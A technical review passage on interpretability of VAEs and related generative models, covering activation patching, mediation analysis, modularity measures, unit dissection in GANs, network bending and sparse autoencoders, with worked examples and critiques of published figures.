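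Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. If both images show a square in the same place, patching cannot reveal units that deal with shape or position. They generally prefer patching to setting activations to zero, which removes everything a unit carries and tends to push the network further from its normal operation.

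### Inserting and freezing

Causal mediation analysis estimates the fraction of the total effect (TE) that passes through a component C, which may be a unit, a channel (one feature map) or a layer. The TE is the change in the latent means when the input changes from x to x̃.

The two studies by Roy and colleagues do this in opposite ways. In the image study, Roy and colleagues run the original input and insert C's activations from the changed input. The resulting change is the mediated effect (ME), and the mediation strength is ME / TE. In the tabular study, Roy and colleagues run the changed input and freeze C at its original activations. If RE is the effect that remains, the mediation ratio is

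(TE − RE) / TE

These fractions can disagree completely, because insertion tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the effect, while freezing tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a latent mean equals max(a, b), and changing the input raises both a and b from 0 to 4. Inserting only the new value of a gives max(4, 0) = 4, so a appears to mediate the whole effect. Freezing only a at its old value gives max(0, 4) = 4, so a appears to mediate none of it. If the latent mean is min(a, b) instead, the two answers swap. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry in circuits with AND and OR gates.

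### Why a whole layer always gets full credit

In the tabular study, the patching effect was almost the same at all three encoder layers for every architecture and dataset. The mediation ratios were close to 1 for every layer and feature group. Roy and colleagues recognise that both results follow from the encoder's structure.

The encoder is a chain, in which each layer receives input only from the layer before it. If C is a whole layer, inserting its activations from the changed input gives

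G(F(x̃)) = μ(x̃)

This is exactly what the encoder would produce for the changed input, so ME equals TE. Freezing the whole layer gives G(F(x)) = μ(x), so RE is 0 and the mediation ratio is 1. The argument holds at every layer and for any weights, and it applies equally to a decoder without skip connections.

The patching profile is flat for the same reason. Replacing any layer's activations moves the latent means from those of the target to those of the source. The patching effect is therefore just the distance between the two inputs' latent means, which one could measure without patching. β-VAE had the smallest effect on every dataset because its encoder places different inputs closer together, so this result gives no information about its layers.

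Roy and colleagues also try to isolate each layer's direct contribution by subtracting the next layer's patching effect from its own. They prove that these contributions add up to the total. But if the effect is 2.4 at all three layers, the contributions are 0, 0 and 2.4. The method attributes the whole effect to the last layer because there is no next layer to subtract, even if the first two layers did most of the computation.

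Two of the study's interpretations need correcting. It concludes that the encoder behaves almost linearly because it found no mediation ratios outside the range from 0 to 1, but a strongly nonlinear chain would give the same result. It also attributes a slight upward trend in some dSprites profiles to nonlinear compression, but compression cannot change the identity above. The trend could come from using different pairs of inputs for different layers.

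Replacing a whole component's output can be informative when the network has skip connections, but only if the signal can bypass that component. In a residual block that outputs h + R(h), everything that follows depends on h, so a replacement for h determines all of it. Replacing only R(h) leaves the direct contribution of h intact, so the result can show how much R adds.

### What the image study could have replaced

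In the image study, the three encoder layers of a β-VAE trained on dSprites have mediation strengths of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 for shape. Roy and colleagues conclude that the first two layers encode most of the factor-specific information and the third only refines it.

Convolutional encoders do not escape saturation, although the tabular study suggests that they do because their spatial structure lets some information flow outside the sequence. A convolutional filter covers only part of the previous layer's maps, but the second layer as a whole still depends only on the first. Replacing all 32 feature maps of the first layer therefore fixes everything after it, just as in a fully connected network. In the image study's encoder, each layer also depends only on the one before it, so the study's figures cannot come from replacing whole layers.

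The study defines the procedure as replacing "only C's activations" while keeping all others from the original input. Taken literally, this would also hold the later layers at their original values, so a change in the first or second layer could not reach the bottleneck, and only the third layer would have any effect. The table compares these possibilities with the published figures.

| Procedure or result | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
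|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer replaced, later layers recomputed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole layer replaced, all other layers held fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tabular study, all models | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Image study, β-VAE, shape | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| Earlier version of the image study, β-VAE, shape | 0.357 | 0.501 | 0.613 |

A third possibility is that the figures are averages over single channels. The earlier version, which covered only three architectures, supports this. It gives mediation strengths of about 0.6 for the best channels of the first layer, but only 0.36 to 0.51 for the layer itself. However, if the channels shared the effect equally and their contributions added up, the averages for the three layers would be 0.031, 0.016 and 0.008 (1/32, 1/64 and 1/128). The published figures are well above these values in the first two layers and well below in the third. Interactions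 between channels might explain the difference, but only the code would show which activations the researchers replaced.

Whatever the procedure was, the figure of 0.001 can't mean that the third layer is unimportant, because all information about shape has to pass through it. If the researchers replaced small parts of the layer, the low figure would suggest that the information is spread across many units, or that the parts they tested carried little of it.

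Another reason for caution is that mediation in the β-VAE rose with depth in the earlier version but almost vanished in the revised one. The revised version also lists mediation values of about 190 to 590 for complete models, which cannot be the ratio that the paper defines. The finding that penalties leave the convolutional layers largely unchanged rests partly on these mediation figures, so the similarity scores from Bonheme and Grzes are better evidence for it.

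### Circuit modularity

The image study's other layer-level measure is circuit modularity. The researchers change one factor of the input at a time, such as scale or position, and record how much each unit in a layer changes. For each pair of factors i and j, they calculate the correlation ρ between the two lists of changes. Modularity is

M = 1 − average of |ρ(Δaᵢ, Δaⱼ)| over all pairs

A value near 0 means that different factors change the units in nearly the same pattern. If there are ten latent dimensions and each factor changes only its own dimension, all by the same amount, every correlation is −1/9 and M is 0.89.

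On 3DShapes, modularity was almost entirely confined to the latent layer, where it ranged from 0.16 for FactorVAE to 0.80 for DIP-VAE-II among the continuous models. It was close to zero in most convolutional layers. The exception was the third decoder layer, where it was 0.08 to 0.16 in several models. Roy and colleagues conclude that factor-specific computation emerges at the bottleneck, not in the convolutional layers.

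This pattern does not hold on every dataset. On dSprites, the latent layer's modularity was 0.132 for the standard VAE and only 0.001 for the β-VAE, the same model that produced the mediation figures above. No model exceeded 0.034 on MPI3D or 0.026 on SmallNORB, so the bottleneck had little modularity on those two datasets.

Modularity also does not track disentanglement. In the dSprites sweep from the previous section, modularity fell from 0.042 to 0.001 as β rose from 1 to 16, although DCI disentanglement rose overall. If a latent layer can separate factors fairly well with almost no modularity, a low modularity score in a convolutional layer is poor evidence that the layer lacks factor-specific computation.

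A score of 0.001 is strange because it requires an average correlation of 0.999 between the responses to different factors. The interventions may not have isolated the factors. If the changed images also differed from the originals in other ways, every intervention would produce roughly the same average response. This would also explain why the mediation figures for all five dSprites factors were within 0.01 of each other. Researchers could check this on dSprites by using pairs of images that differ in only one factor, since the dataset contains every combination of its factors. The same check would be difficult on CelebA because two real photographs rarely differ in just one attribute.

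The earlier version again reported nearly the opposite, with a modularity of exactly 1.000 in the first two encoder layers of all three architectures. That would require zero correlation between every pair of responses, which is hard to believe for real activations, so the calculation may contain an error.

The tabular study uses the same name for a different measure, based on how evenly each latent dimension responds to groups of input features. It is 0 if every dimension responds equally to all groups and 1 if each responds to only one group. The average was 26% lower on the four tables (0.092) than on dSprites (0.125), although the abstract gives the difference as about 50%. Across all models, the score was 0.099 with meaningful feature groups and 0.080 with randomly assigned ones, so most of it does not depend on the groups being meaningful. Since this measure covers only the bottleneck,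 it cannot test the claim about inner layers.

### Low modularity with complete information

Even a correctly measured modularity near zero is compatible with a layer that represents every factor perfectly. Suppose four units depend on scale s and position p as follows:

(10(s + p), s − p, p − s, −10(s + p))

Raising s by 1 changes the units by (10, 1, −1, −10), and raising p by 1 changes them by (10, −1, 1, −10). The correlation between these changes is 0.98, so M is 0.02. But the next layer can recover scale exactly by adding half of the second unit to 1/20 of the first, and position by subtracting half of the second from 1/20 of the first. All four units respond to both factors, and only the small responses of the second and third units differ between the factors.

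Another reason for low modularity in convolutional layers is that a small sprite affects only the units near it, so changing any of its properties alters roughly the same part of the feature maps. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 units lie near the sprite. Two interventions each change these units by an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leave the others unchanged. Even if the two sets of changes are uncorrelated within those 100 units, their correlation over the whole layer is 0.78. The measure would then mostly reflect that both factors belong to the same object.

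A plausible narrower claim is that the factors don't have separate units until the bottleneck, where the KL penalty favours separate axes. That would describe how the layers arrange information but leave open where the encoder computes each factor.

### Patching one unit or one direction

Partial patching can reveal differences between layers that whole-layer patching hides. In this example, the target is the sprite from the discussion of heat maps, with edges at 10 and 18, a width of 8 and a centre of 14. The source has edges at 12 and 24, a width of 12 and a centre of 18. Suppose that the encoder's first layer holds the two edge positions, the second layer computes the width and centre, and the latent means copy these two values.

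The aim is to transfer only the width, which should give a width of 12 and a centre of 14.

| What comes from the source | Result in layer 1 (width, centre) | Result in layer 2 (width, centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (12, 18) | (12, 18) |
| First unit only | (6, 15) | (12, 14) |
| Second unit only | (14, 17) | (8, 18) |
| Width direction only | (12, 14) | (12, 14) |

Patching a whole layer gives the same result for both layers. Patching single units shows that width has its own unit in the second layer but not in the first, where replacing the activation for either edge also moves the centre.

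The last row replaces a direction instead of a unit. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

h_patched = h_target + v × (v · (h_source − h_target))

In the first layer, the width direction is (−0.71, 0.71), because moving the edges equally far in opposite directions changes the width but not the centre. The source and target differ by (2, 6), and the component of this difference along the width direction is (−2, 2). Adding it to (10, 18) gives edges at 8 and 20, which have the required width and centre. We can therefore change the width independently of the centre in the first layer, even though neither unit represents width.

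In a real encoder, one would have to find the direction, for example with a concept activation vector or distributed alignment search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search as patching in a transformed set of axes. The method learns a transform that makes swapping certain coordinates produce the desired output, then tests it on new pairs. The transform should stay simple because, according to an argument Grant and colleagues cite, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear one could match a network to almost any proposed set of variables.

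Path patching is even more specific, because it lets a replaced activation reach only one chosen unit in a later layer. For example, the width unit could receive the source's left edge while the centre unit still receives the target's. The width would change to 6 and the centre would stay at 14, which isolates the left edge's contribution to width.

### Activations that no input produces

The advantage of whole-layer patching in a chain is that the replaced layer always holds activations from a real input. Partial patching brings back the problem of combinations that no real input would produce. If the source's edges are at 24 and 32 and the target's are at 10 and 18, replacing only the left edge gives edges at 24 and 18, so the sprite's width is −6.

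Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single units will eventually produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally, unless the set of natural activations is a box aligned with the units. Width and centre nearly meet this condition, since most widths can occur with most centres, but the two edge positions do not, because the left edge must always be the smaller number.

Unnatural activations have no effect on the next layer's output if that output does not depend on the direction in which they are unusual. In other cases, they can misleadingly appear to confirm an explanation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one hidden unit is zero for every natural input. They add the average difference between classes A and B to the activations of a class B input, and the network's classification switches to class A as expected. But the switch comes entirely from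 the hidden unit that is normally zero, so it does not show how the network normally recognises class A. They also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the classification in another.

To limit the problem, they add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended properties. In a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still succeeded more than 99% of the time. A smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, so they also suggest checking which units a patch switches on. For a VAE, one could count the units that are active in the patched run but not for any real input with the same concept values.

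### Counting single-concept units

Activation-based and effect-based methods can also disagree about what a unit represents. The earlier version of the image study reported that 27–59% of units responded to a single concept, while the revised version reported 100% for every architecture and dataset. Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to a change of method. The first count was based on how each unit's activation changed when a factor of the input changed, and the second on how latent dimensions affected the decoder's output.

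Activation-based and effect-based counts can disagree about a unit and both be correct. Suppose unit a equals scale plus position, unit b equals position, and the next layer computes a − b, which is scale. Unit a responds to both factors, so an activation-based count would not classify it as a single-concept unit. But patching a alone affects only the scale value in the next layer, so an effect-based count would classify it as one.

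This does not make the 100% figure credible, because that figure includes the standard VAE on dSprites, whose low DCI disentanglement shows that its latent dimensions mix factors. Causal effect strength is also a single number per dimension, not tied to any factor, so dividing it among factors takes a further step, which may have produced the uniform result. The two versions also seem to count different things, since the first describes responses of individual neurons and the second describes latent dimensions. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many inner units represent one concept.

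### Swapping channels in a decoder

Both Roy studies report mediation only for encoder layers. The image study also gives modularity scores for decoder layers, but these measure how units respond, not how later layers use those responses. The image study's patching method has no summary score, a limitation Roy and colleagues acknowledge.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, tested the decoder of a β-VAE they had trained on CelebA by swapping groups of channels between two generated faces. They decoded two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, up to a middle layer, replaced some of the first face's channels with the corresponding channels from the second, and ran the rest of the decoder.

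To choose the groups, they first swapped one channel at a time and calculated an influence map:

IM(C) = average of |Y(z₁ with channels C from z₂) − Y(z₁)|

Here Y is the output image, and the average is over many random pairs of latent vectors. The map shows which pixels depend on the channel. The researchers smoothed each map, kept the highest quarter of its values, and grouped channels with similar maps.

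The channels fell into three groups, roughly corresponding to the face, the hair and the background. When the researchers repeated the grouping on partly different sets of channels, more than 90% of the shared channels received the same label. Agreement dropped considerably with four groups. In the example images, swapping the face group transferred facial features to the other picture, preserved that picture's hair and left no visible breaks.

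This is evidence that separable structure also exists outside the bottleneck, at least in decoders. But the method groups channels by where they affect the image, and in CelebA the face, hair and background occupy fairly predictable regions. The method could not separate a sprite's scale from its shape, because both affect the same pixels. The evidence that swaps in the VAE look realistic also consists of selected examples.

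Besserve and colleagues define a condition, modularity, under which any swap produces an image that the decoder could have generated anyway. A group of channels is modular if every set of values it can take can occur together with every set of values the other channels can take. This is guaranteed if the two groups depend on separate latent dimensions, but many decoders mix all latent dimensions in their first layer, so the two groups will often share dimensions. For example, if two channels hold z and 2z, replacing the second channel's value at z = 1 with its value at z = 2 gives (1, 4), which no value of z can produce.

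When concepts share pixels, one would need to patch directions and measure concepts instead of pixels. In the dSprites decoder, one could take the activations for two latent vectors and, at each layer, transfer the component along a scale direction from one to the other, then measure the area and centre of the resulting sprite. A good scale direction would change the sprite's area without moving its centre. An untrained decoder would again be a useful baseline.

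The same approach could test how MeasureVAE's decoder controls rhythm. Replacing the beat network's entire output for one beat would probably transfer most of that beat's notes, but it wouldn't show how the output represents them. A more informative test would find a direction in the output that predicts the number of notes in the beat, then copy only the component along that direction from a beat with five notes to one with two. If the second beat then had five notes but kept its original pitch range, the beat network's output would contain a usable signal for the number of notes. If the patch changed both rhythm and pitch, or the note density of later beats, the direction would carry more than the note count.

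## Features inside related generative networks

Patching tests units or directions that someone has already chosen. Researchers have also searched whole layers of image generators for units that correspond to objects, starting with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Like a VAE decoder, the generator turns a random latent vector into an image through layers of increasing resolution, but a GAN normally has no encoder, and its images tend to be sharper than a VAE's.

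### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, point out that a layer's activations determine the whole image, so they must contain information about every visible object. What they wanted to find out was whether individual units correspond to objects. A unit here means one whole feature map. Their test works as follows:

1. Generate an image, enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold.
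2. Use a separate segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tree.
3. Repeat for many images, then divide the number of pixels that both masks share by the number that at least one of them covers.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that a unit and an object share, divided by the number that either covers. If a unit marks 30 pixels, a tree covers 40, and they share 20, the IoU is 20/50, or 0.4. In a network that generates images of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Of the 512 units in its layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables.

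In a generator of living-room images with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects, but many in layers 4 to 7 did. From layer 10 onwards, the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

At least in the comparison of scene types, the thresholds for a match were low. A unit matched an object if their IoU was above 0.05 and they agreed on more than 75% of pixels. Suppose a unit's mask and an object each cover a tenth of the image, in unrelated places. On average, they share 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, so the IoU is 0.053. They also agree on 82% of the pixels, so they would count as a match despite being unrelated. Counts of matching units therefore need a baseline, such as the count when masks are paired with the wrong images.

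A check with human annotators is more reassuring. They agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units in one layer. The method labelled 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels.

Bau and colleagues suggest applying the method to VAEs but do not test this. Blurry outputs would be an obstacle, because the segmentation network made mistakes on distorted images from an older GAN, labeling parts of bedrooms as "sky" and "ground". They dealt with this by excluding the units associated with the least realistic images, but that would not help if a VAE blurs all its images.

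The encoder can help avoid this problem. One can segment a sharp photograph, compare the masks with the encoder's feature maps, and reuse the masks for the decoder's maps if the reconstruction keeps objects in place. On dSprites, the white pixels already give an exact mask. But IoU measures only where a unit is active, so, like Besserve and colleagues' influence maps, it can't distinguish properties that affect the same pixels.

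### Switching units off and on

A unit can be active where trees appear without helping to produce them. Bau and colleagues therefore set units to zero (ablation) or to their average value where the object is present (insertion). The average causal effect is the share of pixels showing the object after insertion minus the share after ablation, divided by the object's usual share. If trees usually cover 10% of pixels, but cover 25% after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.10 = 2.

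Objects usually depend on several units. To find a good set, the researchers gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to maximise the causal effect while penalising large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Switching on "door" units in a church generator produced doors in a matching style on buildings, but not in the sky or on trees. Switching them on near a building also changed the last layer more than switching them on elsewhere. A unit's effect therefore depends on its surroundings, and an average effect hides this.

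The best-controlled result concerns visual errors. The researchers identified 20 units that were active in images with obvious flaws. Switching them off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units barely changed it (43.17).

In a small VAE, researchers would need to switch off fewer units. Twenty units are 4% of a layer with 512 feature maps, but more than 60% of the last inner layer of the dSprites decoder, which has 32. They would have to switch off one or two units at a time and compare the result with that of switching off random sets of the same size.

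### Layout early, colour late

StyleGAN, a later design, converts the random vector z into another vector, w, and feeds w into every layer of the generator. Researchers can therefore change w for only some layers. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, used this to study a 14-layer generator of indoor scenes.

They used existing classifiers to score 500,000 generated images for properties such as indoor lighting. For each property, they fitted a linear boundary between the latent vectors of the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images. Then they moved the latent vector w across the boundary in different layers. They also asked 20 people which group of layers was best for changing each property.

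| Property | Best layers | Share of answers choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 1–2 | 95% |
| Objects | 3–6 | 90% |
| Attributes, such as lighting | 7–12 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 13–14 | 75% |

The user study is useful because the automatic score has a flaw. It averages the rises in the classifier's output but counts every fall as zero. A change that raises the output by 0.2 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half would score 0.1, although its average effect is zero.

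Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions without labels by applying principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation, to many samples of w. In a face generator, the second component changed both head rotation and apparent gender, but applying it only to the first three layers mainly rotated the head. Another component, restricted to two middle layers, changed hair colour. Some properties remained linked. For example, making a car sportier also tended to put it on an open road.

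These components describe w, which is closer to a bottleneck than to an inner layer. For BigGAN, a generator without a comparable w, Härkönen and colleagues analysed the activations of the first linear layer instead. They then found the latent direction u that best corresponds to each component by regression. If x is an image's coordinate along the component and z its latent vector, then

u = Σ xz / Σ x²

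where the sums run over the samples. If x = 2z₁, for example, u is 0.5 along the first latent dimension, so raising z₁ by 0.5 raises x by 1. But if x = z₁² − 1, u is approximately zero, even though z₁ determines x completely. This second case cannot arise in a linear layer, but it can in later ones, which may partly explain why the researchers got less useful controls from them.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied individual channels. Each layer of StyleGAN2 converts w into one scaling parameter per channel, and their face generator had 6,048 such parameters for its feature maps. For 1,000 images, they computed which pixels responded most to each parameter. They found 1,871 parameters that each consistently affected one region, most of them in the middle layers. Separate parameters controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

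The channel parameters had a DCI disentanglement of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for w and 0.31 for z. Their larger number of dimensions doesn't fully explain this. In a separate test, the channel parameters scored 0.63, while a version of w with a different vector for each layer scored 0.54 despite having slightly more dimensions in total. In this generator, the channel parameters separated attributes better than the latent space did, so the bottleneck of a VAE may not always be its most disentangled part.

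The exact procedures do not transfer to an ordinary VAE decoder, because its latent vector enters only at the first layer. The nearest equivalents are multiplying one decoder channel by a constant or adding a principal component to one layer's activations. The order from layout to colour may partly carry over, since early decoder layers also have coarse grids that suit large-scale structure. But the dSprites decoder has only three inner layers, and a decoder that blurs textures may have few features that represent them.

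Real images are easier to study in a VAE than in a GAN because the VAE's encoder provides a latent vector for each image directly. A GAN needs an optimisation procedure or an additional encoder to find that vector, and Wu and colleagues combined these two methods.

### Bending feature maps in an audio VAE

Network bending inserts an extra operation between two layers of a trained generator and leaves the weights unchanged. The operation can switch off, multiply or rotate feature maps, or shrink or enlarge their active areas (erosion and dilation). Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, developed the method mainly for artists and applied it to StyleGAN2 and the decoder of a VAE.

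The researchers trained the VAE on spectrograms of 3,461 music tracks. A spectrogram is a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The inner layers of the decoder had 512, 256, 128 and 64 feature maps. To get a manageable number of controls, the researchers trained a small network for each layer to recognise which map an activation pattern came from. They then used that network's internal summary of ten numbers to sort the maps into four or five groups per layer. This method groups maps by where they are active, whereas Besserve and colleagues had grouped them by their effect on the output.

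Switching off one group in the first layer removed the transients (sharp onsets) from a reconstructed track, and doubling it made them stronger. In the third layer, eroding another group weakened the low and middle frequencies, and dilating it strengthened them. These opposite effects make the interpretation more convincing than ablation alone would. But the evidence is spectrograms of a single track, so it doesn't show how consistently the groups behave. Measuring onset strength and the energy in each frequency band over many recordings would test this. The encoder makes it possible to compare each altered output with the VAE's normal reconstruction of the same recording.

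Broad and colleagues also argue that ablation can miss what a group does. In a church generator, switching off one group had little visible effect, but multiplying its activations by five removed the trees and changed the building. They attribute the small effect of switching it off to redundancy, since other features can compensate when a group is missing. Multiplying by five may instead have produced unnatural activations, with the problems that Grant and colleagues describe. Trying several factors between 0 and 2 would help distinguish these explanations.

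Later projects have extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) presents the approach as a way for artists to build an intuitive understanding of a model, and *AttentionBender* (2026) manipulates attention inside video generators.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The methods above mostly start from a layer's own channels. They can miss a concept that corresponds to a direction across many channels, like the width direction in the earlier example with two edge positions. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions from the activations themselves, without labels. For an activation vector x, it computes

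f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The vector f holds the features, usually several times as many as there are units in x. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard form, in which every column has a fixed length. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns.

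Suppose a layer has two units and a sparse autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activations (3, 3) from the first two features with values of 3 and 3, for a total of 6, or from the third alone with a value of 4.24. The penalty favours the smaller total, so one feature represents a pattern that involves both units.

The L1 penalty also makes feature values too small. If only one feature is active and its ideal value is a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the value of 4.24 becomes 3.74. A common alternative is to drop the penalty, keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) uses this top-k version on the inner layers of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music.

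In a convolutional VAE, x can be all of a layer's activations or only those at one position. Flattening the 128 maps of the dSprites network's third encoder layer gives 8,192 values. A sparse autoencoder with twice as many features would need about 268 million weights, but it can learn features that depend on the whole sprite. Treating each position as a separate example gives only 128 values at a time, so a sparse autoencoder with 512 features would need about 131,000 weights. This also lets the same feature apply anywhere in the image.

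### Naming features and testing the names

Training produces numbered features, which someone then has to interpret. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The usual method is to look at the inputs that activate the feature most. *AR&D* (2026) automates this for a language model that processes audio. For each feature, it selects the most and least representative clips, generates captions for the most representative ones, and summarises those captions as a name.

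A feature name based on a few striking examples may not fit the other examples that activate the feature. To test this, a language model can write a description from some examples and then use it to predict which new examples activate the feature. The new set should contain similar numbers of active and inactive examples, because if a feature is active for only 1% of them, always predicting "inactive" would be right 99% of the time. For VAEs trained on dSprites or melodies, known factors allow a more direct test of whether a feature responds to a concept across its whole range.

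To test whether the network uses a feature, one can change the activations along the feature's direction d:

x′ = x + αd

and run the remaining layers. Setting α to minus the feature's current value removes its contribution. It is better to edit x than to replace it with the reconstruction x̂, because x also contains whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to capture, and losing that could change the output too.

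### Inner layers of diffusion models

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on inner layers of SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate an image from a text prompt in a single step. They chose the four of its eleven transformer blocks that influence the image most. Each block adds its result to its input, and they analysed only this addition, so the features describe what the block contributes. They used 1.5 million prompts with 16×16 positions each, which gave 384 million training vectors per block.

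To test the features, they generated two images from the same noise with similar prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They copied features from one animal's region into the other run, then measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original image. Patching learned features in this way gave finer control than copying individual neurons or whole activations.

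According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), the block before the middle of the network controls overall composition, and the middle block captures low-level semantics. The first of the two later blocks adds structural detail, and the second refines colour and style. In tests by Surkov and colleagues, the detail block was the most effective for adding, deleting or changing objects, and the style block for changing colours and backgrounds. The order of these roles resembles that in StyleGAN, although the two designs differ considerably.

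When each block has its own sparse autoencoder, the features differ between blocks, which makes it hard to follow one concept through the network. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on the same four blocks of the related model SDXL, covering all 50 steps of noise removal. It left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for separate autoencoders, although the separate ones were run on different activations, from single-step generation. Activity related to a concept moved from the earliest block to later blocks as generation proceeded. Training penalized differences between the blocks' average features, which accounts for part of the similarity between blocks.

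Lei and Yao also used the features to remove concepts. Of 139 prompts whose images had triggered a nudity detector, only one still produced an image that did so after the intervention. But they set the strength to 5, where 1 would roughly cancel the highest-ranked feature, so the intervention could push activations well past zero, up to a cap on the total change. This is strong evidence that the features can control the images, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them. The selected features also varied with the random seed, with an overlap score of 0.525, which means that about seven of the ten stayed the same.

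*CASL* (2026) names features as part of its method. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the inner activations of a diffusion model, uses labelled data to learn a linear link between the features and chosen concepts, then checks the link by intervention.

None of these studies explains a VAE decoder, although many such systems contain a VAE. Modern diffusion models typically work on the latent values of a separately trained VAE, whose decoder then produces the pixels (*Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, 2025). In the VAE of the image generator Flux, each latent position corresponds to an 8×8 patch of the image, so one could try matching features to objects at the bottleneck as well as in the decoder.

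A shared set of features would be particularly useful for comparing an encoder with a decoder. In the dSprites network, the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer have the same shape, so one could train a single sparse autoencoder on both. If an orientation feature were active before the bottleneck but not after it, this would suggest where the information was lost. One should leave out the penalty that makes layers more similar, since it could hide such a difference.

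### Sparse autoencoders on VAEs

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied three audio autoencoders, one of them a VAE, but only at the bottleneck. They trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the sparse autoencoder features. Accuracy was 0.75–0.87 for pitch, which had 66 classes, but only 0.17–0.46 for timbre, which had 20. They give no results for probes on the original latent values, so the sparse features may not have made pitch any easier to predict.

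Paek and colleagues changed a sound by adding a probe's weights for a target, such as the note C5, to the sparse features and decoding the result. In the example shown, the chosen property changed and the others stayed largely the same. They also applied the probes to a music generator that works in the VAE's latent space. Over 32 generation steps, pitch settled around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. They next plan to study RAVE, the model whose decoder layers McCallum and Grierson probed.

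In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) come closest to explaining a VAE's inner layers. They attached one sparse autoencoder to a flattened convolutional layer with 4,096 activations, apparently in the encoder, and another to the ten latent values. After initial training, they trained the VAE and the sparse autoencoders together while reducing the number of active features from 500 to 50.

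Many of the 8,192 features for the convolutional layer went dead, meaning they were active for fewer than 0.1% of inputs. The share of dead features rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on 3DShapes. With an L1 penalty instead of top-k, the share reached 41.7% and 90.6%. Another 100 epochs of training revived almost none on dSprites and only about 3% on 3DShapes.

Roy and colleagues describe this as a collapse of interpretability and find it paradoxical that MIG and reconstruction error stayed stable. But a dead feature is unused capacity in the sparse autoencoder, not a concept the VAE has lost. Five factors hardly require 8,192 features, and MIG measures the latent dimensions, so it need not change when features of another layer go dead.

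The number of features that specialise in one factor would be more informative, but the paper's figures for dSprites conflict. One table reports 1,188 such features with 50 features active, while another reports 1,188 with 500 active and 328 with 50. Even 328 is far more than the five factors in dSprites. A sparse autoencoder may split a continuous property such as horizontal position into many features, each covering a narrow range, so a large count does not mean it has found many concepts.

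The study doesn't test any feature by intervention. A more direct test would keep the trained VAE fixed, replace one layer's activations with their sparse reconstruction, and measure how much worse the output gets. One could then remove features one at a time and check whether, for example, scale changes while position stays the same. Small VAEs with known factors suit this test because the features can be checked against those factors, though these models may not pack as many concepts into few units as large generators do.

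### Latent variables at several depths

A hierarchical VAE has latent variables at several depths instead of a single bottleneck. In a simple two-level version, the upper level z₂ determines a prior for the lower level z₁, and the decoder produces the image from z₁. The training objective is

E[log p(x|z₁)] − E[KL(q(z₁|x, z₂) ‖ p(z₁|z₂))] − KL(q(z₂|x) ‖ p(z₂))

Each level of latent variables in a hierarchical VAE has its own KL term, which measures the penalty the model incurs for using that level. A standard VAE has a KL term only at the bottleneck.

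In image models, upper levels often have coarser grids than lower ones, which suits the upper levels to layout and the lower levels to detail. Training does not enforce this division, so one has to test it. To see what the upper level determines, one can keep z₂ fixed, draw new values of z₁ from p(z₁|z₂), and look for what the resulting images have in common. Changing z₂ while keeping z₁ fixed would not affect the output in this version, since the decoder receives only z₁. In designs where every level also feeds directly into the decoder, one can change the latent variables at a single level for the layers that follow it, much as with StyleGAN.

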